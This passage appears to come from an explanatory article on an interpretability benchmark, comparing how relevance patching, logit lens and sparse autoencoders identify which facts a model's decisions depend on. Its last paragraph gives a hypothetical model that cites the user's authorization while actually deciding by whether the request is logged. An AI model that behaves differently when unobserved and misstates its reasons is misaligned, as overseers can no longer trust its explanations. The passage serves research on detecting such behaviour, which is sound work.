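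To see why most of the tools failed, the researchers examined several tools' scores for individual facts in a car-buying scenario. Whether a fact was part of the rule accounted for about 56% of the variation in relevance patching scores, but only about 2% of the variation in logit lens scores. The logit lens scores depended mainly on which fact was being scored, so "colour" might score highly whether or not the model used it. Scores from the sparse autoencoders were no better than chance at separating facts in the rule from the others. The tools that failed could show that the model had registered a fact without showing that its answer depended on it.

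Two differences between the experiments could explain the apparent conflict with SHIFT's success. Gender and nursing are common subjects in ordinary text, so an autoencoder trained on such text is likely to have features for them. Zhong and colleagues used ready-made autoencoders trained before the model learned its rule, which may have no feature for "estimated risk above 70". Their inspector also worked from automatic descriptions of the features, while Marks and colleagues read the underlying passages. Finding out which difference matters would require running SHIFT on Pando's models.

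The benchmark tests only whether an inspector can find out what a model relies on. Its rules are random, so there are no good reasons to recognize, and knowing about cars would not help predict which ones a model will buy. Even for this first judgement, the results are discouraging for tasks beyond human expertise. When the rule used four facts and the model gave no explanation, no tool raised the inspector's accuracy above 61%. A model that outperforms every expert may well use more than four facts.

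Relevance patching was better at identifying the facts in a rule than at recovering the exact rule. A practitioner could use it to check a model's explanation of its own decision. If the model cites the user's authorization but relevance patching points to whether the request is being logged, the practitioner has reason to distrust the explanation. Common sense is enough to judge that logging is a bad reason, since a request doesn't become acceptable just because nobody is recording it. But if the tool pointed to a pattern in a protein that no biologist had noticed, the practitioner couldn't use common sense or an expert's list to judge whether the model was right to use it.
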